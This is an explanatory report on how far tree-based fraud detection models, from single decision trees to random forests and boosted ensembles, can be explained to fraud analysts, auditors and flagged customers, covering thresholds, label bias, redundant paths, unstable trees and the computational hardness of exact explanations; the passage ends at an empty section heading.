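# How well tree-based fraud models can be explained to analysts, auditors and customers

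## What a tree-based fraud model does and who needs it explained

A fraud detection model scores each card payment, insurance claim or benefit application by how closely it resembles past fraud. A bank, retailer or public agency uses the score to decide whether to let the case through, stop it, or have a person review it. Many of these models consist of decision trees, which are series of yes/no questions about a case. One small tree is easy to read, but systems in production often combine hundreds, too many to follow by eye. People still have to act on the scores and check them, and others are affected by the results, so researchers have developed various techniques for explaining what such a model did. An explanation may misdescribe the model, or it may be accurate but too complicated for its reader. Even when readers understand an accurate explanation, it may not improve their decisions.

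### From a case to a score

A model works from features, which are facts about a case in a fixed format, such as the value of an order, the hours since the card's last use, or whether the billing and shipping addresses match. To grow a decision tree, a training program takes a large set of past cases with known outcomes and searches for the question that best separates the fraudulent ones from the honest ones, for example "Is the order worth more than $400?" It repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups, and within the groups after that, until it reaches a preset limit such as six questions in a row. The end points are the tree's leaves. If 60 of the 200 past orders in a leaf were fraudulent, the leaf stores the value 0.30, and every new order that lands there gets that score. The order's path, meaning the sequence of questions and answers that led it there, is a complete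 account of the score. One path might be an order over $400, mismatched addresses, and a card first used within the past hour.

A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. Averaging helps only if the trees differ, so the training program grows each tree on its own random sample of past cases and, at every question, considers only a random handful of the features. Each tree then makes somewhat different mistakes, and many of these cancel out in the average. The statistician Leo Breiman developed the method and, in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), compared single trees with forests on ten datasets, none of them about fraud. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset, so the gain depends a good deal on the data.

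A boosted ensemble also combines many trees, but the training program grows them one after another, and each new tree corrects the sum of those before it. If the trees so far give an order a fraud probability of 0.2 and the order was fraudulent, the shortfall is 0.8. The program grows the next tree to predict such shortfalls across all the past cases, then adds a fraction of that tree's output to the running total. For a yes/no outcome like fraud, the total s can usually be any number, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it to a score between 0 and 1, so a total of −2 becomes about 0.12. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are common software packages for building these models. The XGBoost model in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) has 300 trees, each at most six questions deep, and adds a tenth of each tree's output to the total.

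### Trees beside neural networks

Fraud detection is the leading risk and compliance use of AI in finance, at 58% in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), and boosted ensembles remain a standard method for it. *FraudBench* (2026) describes them as strong baselines for tabular data and widely used in practical risk modelling. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) attributes their popularity in payments to their accuracy and speed at large volumes. In 2025, banking supervisors in Europe held workshops with 13 banks. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that these banks used tree-based models mainly for credit scoring and fraud detection, and neural networks mainly for fraud detection. They warn against generalising from so small a sample.

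Neural networks are increasingly competing with trees, though. From June to October 2026, the payments company Ant International split live card payments between a boosted tree ensemble, an existing neural network and a new one with about 7 billion parameters. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new network's loss rate was 37.88% lower than the trees' when each model could intervene in 0.5% of payments. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026), JPMorganChase's new single model improved card fraud detection by up to 85.5% over the bank's task-specific models. Mastercard is training a neural network on billions of transactions. Trees still do better in some comparisons. *Explainable AI in Financial Fraud Detection* (Diaconu and Pele, 2026) found that XGBoost and CatBoost ranked cases in a public fraud dataset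 better than a neural network that uses the links between transactions.

Accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a fraud model. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* uses XGBoost partly because it works with TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for dividing a tree model's score among its features. A firm that switches to a neural network needs another way to divide the score.

### From a score to an action

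A fraud score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score at which the organisation acts. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that a large online retailer had in production, a random forest that scores orders from 0 to 1000. The retailer automatically approves orders that score under 500 (82.1% of orders) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). The rest, roughly one order in seven, fall into the review band, where the score is inconclusive and a human analyst decides. Analysts also review some orders outside the band because they trigger the retailer's own rules of thumb.

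The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the history of the card or account. The analyst can then approve the order, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

The score is easy to misread as a probability. About 15% of the orders the researchers drew from the review band were fraudulent, so the chance of fraud at a score of 550 out of 1000 is well below 55%.

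The right cut-offs depend on what mistakes cost. Amarasinghe and colleagues put the cost of approving a fraudulent order at three times its value, since the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge to the card processor and may attract more fraud. By their figures, blocking an honest order costs about 0.8 times its value, because it carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the order. If p is the probability of fraud, rejecting is cheaper once 3p exceeds 0.8(1 − p), or when p is above about 21%. The average fraud probability in the review band is lower than that, so blocking all of these orders would cost more than approving them all (assuming that fraudulent and honest orders have similar values). Reviewing them saves the retailer money only if analysts can tell the fraudulent orders from the honest ones.

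Other organisations set the threshold by how many cases they are willing to stop, as Ant International does with its 0.5% limit. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a LightGBM model whose threshold is based on a limit on false alarms and is recalculated from recent scores as traffic changes. Under such a rule, an order can pass on Monday and an identical order with the same score can fail on Friday, because other people's orders have changed the threshold. The order's own features can't explain the difference, so a full explanation of an alert has to include the threshold.

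### Why fraud is hard to learn

Fraud is rare. In the test data in *SR-Fraud* (2026), 813 of 16,140 payments (5.04%) are fraudulent, so a model that approved every payment would be right 95% of the time but catch no fraud. Developers often compensate by giving fraudulent cases extra weight in training. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* sets the weight to the ratio of legitimate to fraudulent transactions, which for data like those in *SR-Fraud* would make each fraudulent payment count about 19 times as much as a legitimate one. This weighting helps the model learn what fraud looks like, but it also pushes scores above the real fraud rates, which is one reason not to read them as probabilities.

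The labels also come late. A retailer typically learns that an order was fraudulent when the real cardholder disputes the charge, and until then the order looks legitimate. *SR-Fraud* includes a CatBoost model that its developers retrain every month, with a delay of two cycles so that the labels have time to settle. Fraudsters change their tactics during the delay, so the model always learns from slightly outdated data.

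The organisation's own decisions also determine which labels it gets. When the retailer rejects an order automatically, the order never ships, no cardholder complains, and nobody finds out whether the rejection was right. Fraud that no one notices goes into the records as an honest sale, and a fraudulent insurance claim or benefit application that no one investigates also goes in as honest. The reliable labels come mostly from cases that a person looked into, which are the ones somebody already found suspicious.

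Ant International avoided part of this problem by having its three models score payments for eight weeks without intervening, then checking the scores against confirmed outcomes. The 0.5% of payments that the boosted trees scored highest included 7.39% of the bad transactions, compared with 29.79% for the new network. But few organisations will want to let suspicious payments through for long, and without such a period a model partly learns who attracted investigation in the past. Even an accurate explanation of such a model can present patterns in past investigations as evidence of fraud.

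### Who needs the explanation, and for what

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), who ran an earlier study at the same retailer, argue in *How can I choose an explainer?* that people in different roles need different things from an explanation because their goals, knowledge and powers to act differ. In fraud detection the main roles are the analyst, the auditor and the person the model flags.

An analyst has to decide whether a particular alert is right while more orders are waiting. A useful explanation quickly points to something the analyst can check, such as a delivery address that has never appeared on the account. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* notes that analysts often compare a transaction with earlier ones to see why the scores differ, and that existing methods offer little help.

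Auditors, whether they work inside the organisation or for a regulator, look at the model as a whole. They have to be able to reproduce its results, so the same version, inputs and thresholds should give the same score months later. They also have to be able to challenge it, by asking whether a feature belongs in the model or whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. None of the 13 banks in the European workshops lets a model keep learning after deployment, and Singh and colleagues connect this to keeping models stable and auditable. The banks had no common understanding of explainability. In the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), compiled from the banks' own statements, most banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some could name the risk drivers behind an output but could not describe the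 detailed decision process.

The flagged person, such as a customer whose payment fails or a claimant whose benefit stops, has the least information, with no access to the model or to anyone else's case. That person needs a reason in ordinary language and a way to dispute it, for instance by showing that the address on file is out of date. An explanation is of little use if nobody has the authority to reverse the decision. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026), which describes an add-on for existing fraud detectors, recommends that deployments keep human review and an appeals path.

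For all of these readers, an explanation should produce trust that matches the model's actual reliability. An analyst, for example, should rely on the score in the kinds of case where the model is usually right and doubt it where the model is usually wrong. But a persuasive list of reasons can raise confidence in a wrong score as easily as in a right one. The retailer's analysts reported more confidence when they had explanations, although their decisions did not improve. A good explanation should sometimes make its reader less confident, and a survey of how much analysts like their explanations will not show whether it does.

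### Readable models and explanations after the fact

An interpretable model is small or simple enough that a person can follow its calculation, so the model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation is a separate calculation, made after training, that summarises what a complex model did. It can be a list of the six features that moved one order's score the most. Jesus and colleagues did not have permission to change the retailer's production model, so they could use only post-hoc methods.

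A post-hoc explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes. If a forest gave an order a high score mainly because the card was new, but the explanation lists mismatched addresses, an analyst could confirm that the addresses differ and accept a false account of the model. An explanation can also be faithful when the model's reasons are bad.

Jesus and colleagues criticise researchers who call a model "interpretable" simply because it belongs to a family such as decision trees. A tree with thousands of leaves is no easier to understand than a forest. Computer scientists sometimes use the word to mean that a computer can generate explanations of a model efficiently, whether or not a person can follow the model. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*

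In 2001, Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He supported the A+ for trees with a study of delays in Colorado's criminal courts, for which he grew a large tree and explained it to an audience of judges. One of its splits separated District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge read the tree easily, but he also inferred a cause that it didn't show. Slow judges were only one possible reason that cases in District N took longer.

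The F is for the model's size. Breiman called it a Herculean task to work out how 100 trees had arrived at a vote. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) illustrates the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy with models that predict household income from survey answers. A single tree that could be written out in four sentences accounted for 28% of the variation in income among people outside the training data. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, accounted for 55%, but writing it out would take 32,000 sentences. Breiman's advice was to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works, which is the order that post-hoc explanation follows.

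## Reading a single decision tree

Suppose a retailer scores orders for fraud with a tree of two questions. The first is whether the order comes from a device the account has never used before. If it doesn't, the score is 0. If it does, the second question is whether the order is worth more than $500. The score is 0.80 if it is and 0 otherwise. Assume that half of all orders come from new devices, half are worth more than $500, and the two facts are independent. The average score is then 0.20, which implies far more fraud than any real retailer would see, but round numbers make the arithmetic easy to check.

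### The tree as a set of rules

Each leaf gives one rule, so the whole tree fits into three sentences:

- If the device is familiar, the score is 0 (half of all orders).
- If the device is new and the order is worth $500 or less, the score is 0 (a quarter).
- If the device is new and the order is worth more than $500, the score is 0.80 (a quarter).

Each path through a decision tree of any size can be written as a rule, and every order matches exactly one rule. If a path tests the same feature more than once, the rule combines the conditions. For example, if the answer to "over $100?" is yes and the answer to "over $500?" is no, the rule needs only one range, over $100 and up to $500. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, store every path as a lower and an upper limit on each numerical feature and a list of allowed categories for each of the others.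 They leave out the sequence of questions because it doesn't affect whether a case fits the rule.

An analyst can explain a score by tracing the order's path down the tree. For example, a $900 order from a new device follows the path "new device, over $500" and scores 0.80. This explanation is faithful because the tree computes the score from exactly these tests. The customer's country and the time of day had no effect on the score because no test on the path used them.

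The path doesn't show how reliable the 0.80 is, though. A leaf with four frauds among five past orders stores the same value as a leaf with 800 among 1,000, so a good display would put the number of orders next to the score. The path also doesn't divide the 0.80 between the device and the amount, whereas feature attributions do.

### When the path is longer than the reason

A $40 order from a new device scores 0. Its path includes both the new device and the small amount, but only the amount matters, because the same order from a familiar device would also score 0. An analyst who read the path as a list of reasons would count the new device as a reason for the low score, when in this tree a new device can only raise a score.

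A sufficient reason is a set of a case's features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. In the notation of Bassan and colleagues, a set S is a sufficient reason for case x if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every combination z of values for the remaining features. The reason is minimal if removing any feature from S would break this guarantee. For the $40 order from a new device, the amount alone is a minimal sufficient reason. For the $900 order from a new device, a sufficient reason needs both the amount and the new device.

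Some cases have several minimal sufficient reasons. For a $40 order from a familiar device, either the device or the amount alone is enough to produce a score of 0. The path includes only the device, because the tree reaches a leaf before testing the amount.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a simple way to cut a path down to a minimal reason. The program removes the path's features one at a time and puts a feature back if the case could reach a leaf with a different output without it. For the $40 order from a new device, the device can be removed because every leaf a small order can reach holds 0. Removing the amount would let the order reach the 0.80 leaf, so the amount goes back. The calculation took a fraction of a second per tree on average. None of the remaining features can be dropped, but a different set of features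 may give a shorter reason. Finding the shortest one is NP-complete even for a single tree, according to Bassan and colleagues, so no known method is fast on every large tree.

Some redundancy in a tree's paths is unavoidable. Suppose a tree has to flag an order if at least one of ten warning signs is present. A "no" about one sign leaves the outcome open, so the tree has to check the signs one by one, whatever the sequence of questions. An order that has only the last sign the tree checks follows a path with nine "no" answers and one "yes", although the "yes" is enough to flag it. Izza and colleagues proved that this happens for any number of signs, even in the smallest tree that gets every case right.

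They also measured redundancy on 67 public datasets, with trees from two training programs. On average, 32.1% of the paths contained at least one unnecessary feature with Interpretable AI, which they limited to six questions in a row, and 46.9% did with ITI. With Interpretable AI, 73% of the paths were redundant on a lending dataset but only 5% on a bank dataset. Methods that search for the best small tree also produced redundant paths, which made up 55% to 75% of the paths in published examples of such trees. In one of these examples, a path contained five features when two were enough.

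Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, people should not call decision trees interpretable. That seems too strong for small trees. On the lending dataset, the redundant paths could lose about a quarter of their features on average, so a path with four features would shrink to three. A redundant path is still a true record of the calculation. The argument is stronger for deep trees. On a thyroid-disease dataset, one path had 40 questions, although five or six features determined the prediction.

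Izza and colleagues define a reason by the predicted class, but a fraud model produces a score, and the leaves of a real fraud tree rarely hold identical values. If small orders from new devices scored 0.02 instead of 0, the small amount would no longer determine the score. It would still determine the decision for a retailer that reviews orders scoring above, say, 0.10. A minimal sufficient reason therefore makes most sense for the action (approve, review or reject), and it can change when the retailer moves a threshold, even if the tree stays the same.

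"Every possible combination" includes combinations that never occur, such as an account opened today with a year of purchases. A reason that must also hold for these can be longer than necessary. Izza and colleagues show how to add rules that exclude them.

### How large a tree people can follow

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested how well business students could use the same kind of model shown as a table, a tree or a set of rules. The students, who had no experience with these formats, classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to the summary in Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, students answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the models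 were larger. They did better with tables than with trees or rules, and found logical questions considerably harder than classifying a new case.

The team that wrote this summary later ran a more detailed study of its own, on trees alone. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, recruited 69 data-mining researchers, computing staff and students, 52 of whom finished all 98 questions. The 11 trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammal and fish, so that everyone knew the subject. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

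| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Work out which facts would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to fall into another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find the unusual property of some members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Following a path through the tree was easy for almost everyone. People had more trouble working out what would have changed the result, which is what a customer with a rejected order usually wants to know. Respondents with a doctorate in data mining got 96% of these questions right, and students got 83%. The gap was wider when they had to find unusual properties, the task closest to an auditor's search for surprises in a model. Respondents with a doctorate got 89% right, and students got 64%.

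When the respondents rated the difficulty of whole trees, their average rating depended almost entirely on the number of leaves (correlation 0.97). When they answered a question about a tree, the depth they had to read to mattered most. On the classification task, a deeper leaf made answers significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, but not less accurate. This suggests that an analyst can cope with a larger tree than an auditor can. If a tree is six questions deep and has 64 leaves, an analyst needs only six answers to explain one alert, while an auditor who wants to approve the tree has to read all 64 rules.

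Wording and layout also mattered. People were slower and made more mistakes when they had to verify a negated statement, and this effect was larger than that of a deeper question or a bigger tree. This matters for fraud trees that check warning signs one by one, because they produce long paths of "no" answers. Respondents also found a tree much easier when its features had meaningful names, so a fraud tree that labels its questions with database codes loses some of its readability.

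A firm size limit is hard to draw from this work. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites five to nine items as the limit of human understanding and compares trees of up to 4 questions in a row with trees of up to 20. The deeper trees gave explanations far longer than that limit and were less accurate, but these were early tests without pruning, the usual way to keep trees from fitting their training data too closely. Piltaver and colleagues found no sudden collapse in comprehension up to 11 leaves, and they warn against extending their results to large trees. Their respondents also had no queue of waiting orders, and they knew more about their subject, animals, than most analysts know about a new fraud pattern.

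Even a tiny decision tree can put off people outside the field. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, some participants called the decision tree the most logical format. But one found a tree with only two features and two layers "more like a program in process" and did not want it on the first screen. Another wanted the tree to mark where their own case fell. Highlighting the path for one case is easy and lets the reader ignore the rest of the tree.

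### How a few new cases can change every explanation

In the retailer's data, the two questions are equally good. Among orders from new devices, 40% are fraudulent, and among orders from familiar devices none are. Among orders over $500, 40% are fraudulent, and among smaller ones none are. The training program has no reason to prefer either question for the top of the tree, so a single new case can settle it. One fraudulent $900 order from a familiar device would make the device question slightly worse, and the program would put the amount first. The scores would hardly change, but the paths would:

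| Order | Path with the device first | Path with the amount first |
|---|---|---|
| $40, familiar device | familiar device | $500 or less |
| $40, new device | new device, $500 or less | $500 or less |
| $900, familiar device | familiar device | over $500, familiar device |
| $900, new device | new device, over $500 | over $500, new device |

The explanations for three of the four kinds of order, which make up 75% of all orders, now contain a different set of facts, even though neither the customers nor the risk has changed.

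Exact ties are unusual in real data, but near-ties are common where features overlap, as account age and the age of the account's oldest device do. Changing the top question also has larger effects than in the toy tree. It splits the past cases into different groups, and the program chooses every later question within those groups, so the change affects the rest of the tree and individual scores.

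*Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review written for physicists, warns that a small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different tree. With enough data the different trees perform equally well, but with small samples their results can vary widely. Fraud data can have this small-sample problem even when a bank has millions of payments, because the program depends on the few fraudulent ones to choose its splits, and each group further down the tree contains fewer of them.

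Retraining can change the questions in a single tree, which matters most when an organisation retrains its model regularly. *SR-Fraud*, for example, describes a CatBoost model that is retrained monthly. If that model were a single tree, analysts used to checking the device first might find a different top question a month later. Customers with similar orders could receive different reasons in March and April, and an auditor checking a March decision would need the March tree.

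Bertsimas and Digalakis tried to reduce the problem without giving up the single tree. They measure how different two trees are by matching each path in one tree with a path in the other and adding up the distances. For a numerical feature, the distance between two paths is the average gap between their lower and upper limits, as a share of the feature's whole range. If order values run from $0 to $1,000, the rules "over $500" and "over $600" are 0.05 apart on that feature. They add a penalty if the paths end in different predictions. They then use this measure to choose, from a collection of candidate trees, the ones that change least when new data arrives. On six medical problems, the trees they chose were 38% more stable on average and lost 4.6% of their predictive power. These figures may not apply to fraud, where offenders change their behaviour on purpose and a good tree sometimes has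 to change with them.

### Many different trees fit about equally well

Bertsimas and Digalakis explain that this instability commonly arises when many models have similar predictive power, so a slight change in the data can alter which one ranks first. The top two models may be nearly equal in accuracy but completely different in structure. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder.

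*Exploring the Decision Forest* (1994) shows that decision trees can fit the same error-free data perfectly and still disagree about a new case. The task was to learn a rule on five yes/no features, where the answer is "yes" if X, Y and Z all hold, or if A and B both hold. Five such features allow only 32 possible cases. In each of 32 trials, the program built every tree that classified 31 of the cases correctly, then tested those trees on the one left out. The smallest trees made more errors than slightly larger ones, because the smallest fully correct tree for this rule has eight questions. Any tree with fewer that is right about the 31 known cases must be wrong about the last one. Preferring the smallest tree, which is tempting when people have to read it, would have led to the wrong rule here.

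If the retailer's tree scored an order 0.80 because the device was new and the amount was over $500, the fraud team is right to record that reason, because that tree made the decision. It doesn't follow that new devices are what distinguishes fraud, since another tree with the same accuracy might have used the delivery address and not the device. Breiman's judge made a similar unsupported inference in blaming the courts of District N.

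An auditor can test how much an explanation depends on the choice of tree by training a few dozen trees on slightly different samples and comparing how they classify the same order. If nearly all of them flag it and most use the device, the device is reasonable to investigate. If half would have approved the order, the path of the chosen tree is a poor basis for telling a customer why the order looked fraudulent. For small problems, the auditor can examine all the near-equal trees, using a technique for listing them that Xin and colleagues developed in 2022, as Bertsimas and Digalakis note.

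When several trees are equally accurate, the organisation can choose among them. If one uses a customer's postcode and another doesn't, the organisation can't defend using the postcode by saying that the model needed it to be accurate.

### Tied scores and a fixed number of reviews

All the orders in a leaf get the same score, so a tree can't produce more distinct scores than it has leaves. The retailer's tree has three leaves and only two distinct scores. *Boosted decision trees* describes the result as spikes in the distribution of the output. This matters little if a team only needs to know whether an order is above or below a threshold. But many fraud teams can review only a certain number of cases a day and want the riskiest ones, and a tree can't rank orders that have the same score.

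Suppose a somewhat larger tree scores 20,000 orders a day for a team that can review 200. One leaf holds 40 orders with a score of 0.60, another holds 900 with a score of 0.15, and the rest score lower. The team reviews the 40 first, which contain about 24 frauds if the scores are accurate. It then has room for 160 of the 900, but these all have the same score, so the tree can't rank them. Picking at random would find about 24 more frauds and leave roughly 111 among the 740 unreviewed orders in that leaf. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the only choices are to review 0.2% of all orders or 4.7%, and the team can review 1%.

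The 900 orders also share the same explanation, because they all follow one path through the tree. An analyst can't use that path to choose which orders to open first, so the choice needs a rule from outside the tree. Reviewing the most valuable orders first makes sense if the chance of fraud in the leaf doesn't depend on the value. Reviewing orders as they arrive would leave the evening's orders unreviewed every day, which fraudsters might notice. Whatever the rule is, it determines who gets reviewed as much as the tree does, so a record of the decision that contains only the score and the path will be incomplete.

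More leaves would break up the ties, but the tree would be harder to read and each leaf would contain fewer past cases to support its score. Adding up the scores of several small trees breaks ties more effectively. Ten trees with three leaves each have up to 3¹⁰ (59,049) combinations of leaves, enough to give most orders a score of their own, but each order then has ten paths to read instead of one.

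## Inspecting the trees inside a forest or boosted ensemble

Production ensembles often have far more than ten trees. Until 2021, the city of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for possible fraud with a boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each with up to nine yes/no questions. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports later tested the model. Anyone with the file for a model this size can open every tree and read up to 4,500 questions and 5,000 leaf values, since a tree with nine questions has ten leaves.

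A case reaches one leaf in every tree, so its score combines 500 leaf values. If the ten-leaf trees are about as balanced as possible, each path has three or four questions, and a full explanation of one score contains about 1,700 answers. An analyst reading one answer every five seconds would need more than two hours per alert. Some fraud models are larger. The XGBoost model in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* has 300 trees, each up to six questions deep, so it could have up to 18,900 questions and 19,200 leaves.

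### What a single tree contributes

In a random forest, every tree is a complete but deliberately rough model, and its leaf values mean the same as in a stand-alone tree. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* that the average of B trees has a variance of ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B. Here σ² is the variance of one tree's score for an order (how much the score would vary if the program regrew the tree from other random samples), and ρ is the correlation between trees. Suppose a single tree's score typically differs from its average by 0.20 and the correlation between trees is 0.1. The average of 500 such trees then varies by only about 0.064, so a reader who opens one tree sees a score about three times as noisy as the forest's.

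The questions in that tree also depend partly on chance. If a model has 100 features and the program considers a random ten at each question, the strongest feature is unavailable nine times out of ten. A tree may start with the hour of the day because the device wasn't among the ten. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues, 2026) warns that even the first question may concern an irrelevant variable, which can lead readers to the wrong conclusion.

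A single tree can also contradict the forest. Suppose the trees are so deep that each leaf contains only fraudulent or only legitimate orders. If an order scores 0.70, then 350 of the 500 trees classified it as fraud and 150 as legitimate, so someone could cite individual trees either to defend the flag or to dispute it.

In a boosted ensemble, the leaf values of later trees are corrections to the earlier trees' predictions. In the retailer's data from the single-tree example, 40% of orders from new devices were fraudulent, against 20% of all orders. Suppose half of the new-device orders had matching billing and shipping addresses and a fraud rate of 30%, while the other half had differing addresses and a rate of 50%. A first tree that splits only on the device gives all new-device orders a score of 0.40. This is 0.10 too high for those with matching addresses, so the second tree gives them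 a leaf value of −0.10. (For simplicity, the example adds each tree's whole output and not a fraction of it.) Their score is then 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, well above the average of 0.20. A reader who saw only the second tree would find "new device, matching addresses, −0.10" and think such an order was safe.

The final conversion to a score between 0 and 1 makes a single leaf value even harder to interpret. A value of +0.5 raises the score from 0.018 to 0.029 if the other trees' values add up to −4, but from 0.50 to 0.62 if they add up to 0.

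### Which explanations are hard to compute

A computer can read all 500 paths in an instant, so it might seem easy to have it condense them into a short, exact reason. Bassan and colleagues studied how much computation this takes. They treat an ensemble as a vote with a yes/no result, such as flag or approve, and compare five questions about one decision:

| Question | One tree | Ensemble of trees |
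|---|---|---|
| Do these facts alone guarantee the decision? | fast | coNP-complete |
| How few facts would have to change to reverse it? | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If the other facts varied, how often would the decision stay the same? | fast | #P-complete |
| What is each feature's Shapley value? | fast | #P-hard |

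A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which the features could be revealed. The Shapley results assume that the features are independent of each other. "Fast" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other labels refer to classes of problems that no known method solves fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

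A single tree is easy to check because it has few leaves. If a tree has ten leaves, a program can check whether a small amount guarantees approval by going through at most ten leaves. In an ensemble, the program has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and 500 trees with ten leaves each have up to 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Many of these are impossible, since no order is both under $100 and over $500, but the program has to find out which.

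The hardness proof for tree ensembles translates difficult logic puzzles into ensembles. In a simple version, the puzzle is to decide whether every possible order matches at least one pattern on a list, where each pattern specifies whether three facts are present or absent. This problem is coNP-complete. The corresponding ensemble has one small tree per pattern, which votes yes if the pattern matches. If there are m patterns, the ensemble also has m − 1 trees that always vote yes, so a single match gives the yes side m of the 2m − 1 votes. The ensemble therefore flags every possible order exactly when every order matches a pattern. A fast way to check which facts guarantee an ensemble's decision would also solve the puzzle quickly.

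The trees in this construction have at most three questions in a row, so keeping the trees small isn't enough to make an ensemble easy to explain. Having few trees does make it easy, because a program can check every combination of leaves. There are at most mᵏ combinations for k trees of m leaves, or 1,000 for three trees with ten leaves each. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five questions in the table have polynomial-time methods, although the exponent rises with the number of trees. The fifth question, finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, is still hard, as it is for one tree, but a program can find a set from which no fact can be dropped.

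Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. Two trees with 2,500 leaves each have at most 6.25 million combinations of leaves. But nobody could read trees that large, so the advice helps people only if software turns them into short explanations.

Worst-case results like these don't show that any particular fraud model is hard to explain. Researchers already use general-purpose logic and optimisation solvers to extract exact reasons from tree ensembles, and a solver may handle a real model quickly even if it would fail on some artificial ensemble. As a shortcut for testing whether some facts about an order guarantee a flag, a program can find the lowest leaf value the order could still reach in each of the 500 trees and add them up. If the sum is above the threshold, the flag is certain. If it is below, the test is inconclusive,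 because the lowest leaf in one tree may require a small order and the lowest leaf in another a large one.

Shapley values are also hard to compute for an ensemble's final yes-or-no decision, but much easier for the total of the trees' outputs behind it. A feature's Shapley value for a sum of trees is the sum of its values for the individual trees, which are fast to compute. TreeSHAP can therefore divide the total of a 500-tree ensemble among its features.

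### Choosing one tree to represent a forest

*Identifying representative trees from ensembles* (Banerjee, Ding and Noone, 2012) proposes choosing the most typical tree for people to read. The method measures the distance between every pair of trees (124,750 pairs in a forest of 500) and selects the tree with the lowest average distance to the rest.

The choice depends on how the distance between trees is measured. The software package *reprtree* compares predictions, using either the Euclidean distance between two trees' numerical outputs or the percentage of cases they classify differently. Kronziel and colleagues compare the variables in the trees' questions. Each question about a variable counts 1 at the top of the tree, ½ on the next level, ¼ on the third and so on, and they divide the sum by the number of levels to get the variable's usage score. If Uᵢ(v) is the score for variable v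 in tree i, the distance between trees i and j is the sum of (Uᵢ(v) − Uⱼ(v))² over all variables.

Either measure can be 0 when the other is not. The retailer's two equally good trees, one with the device question first and the other with the amount first, give every order the same score, so the distance between their predictions is 0. But their usage distance is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, because the device has a usage score of 0.50 in the first tree and 0.25 in the second, and the amount has the reverse. Two trees with the same questions in the same places but with amount thresholds of $500 and $5,000 have a usage distance of 0, although they score many orders differently. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) uses a third measure, which compares the thresholds in the trees' rules and ignores the sequence of questions.

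*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of summarising a forest on 11 simulated problems and 67 public datasets. On the public datasets, the representative tree matched the forest's use of variables better than any other summary. It was worse at reproducing the forest's numerical predictions and was often too big to read. On simulated classification problems it had 25 to 76 questions, while several other summaries had fewer than ten. In one simulation with a numerical outcome, it had 671 questions and used all 100 variables, though only eight affected the outcome. Averaging across trees reduces the effect of such irrelevant questions on the forest's predictions, but a person reading a single tree sees all of that tree's irrelevant questions.

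An artificial representative tree is a shorter alternative. A program builds it from the forest's own questions, adding at each step the one that brings the new tree closest to the forest. In the classification simulations these trees had only two to five questions, and Kronziel and colleagues found that they rarely included irrelevant variables. But the artificial tree isn't part of the model, and no order's score ever came from it. (Other methods extract a short list of rules that can replace the forest altogether.)

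Kronziel and colleagues also sorted each forest's trees into up to ten clusters of similar trees and chose one tree to represent each cluster. Larger sets of these trees matched the forest's predictions more closely. On public datasets with numerical outcomes, however, larger sets of randomly picked trees often matched the forest almost as well, so averaging probably accounts for much of the improvement. The study didn't test human readers, so it can't show whether people understand a forest better after seeing five typical trees than after seeing one.

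### What early and late trees account for

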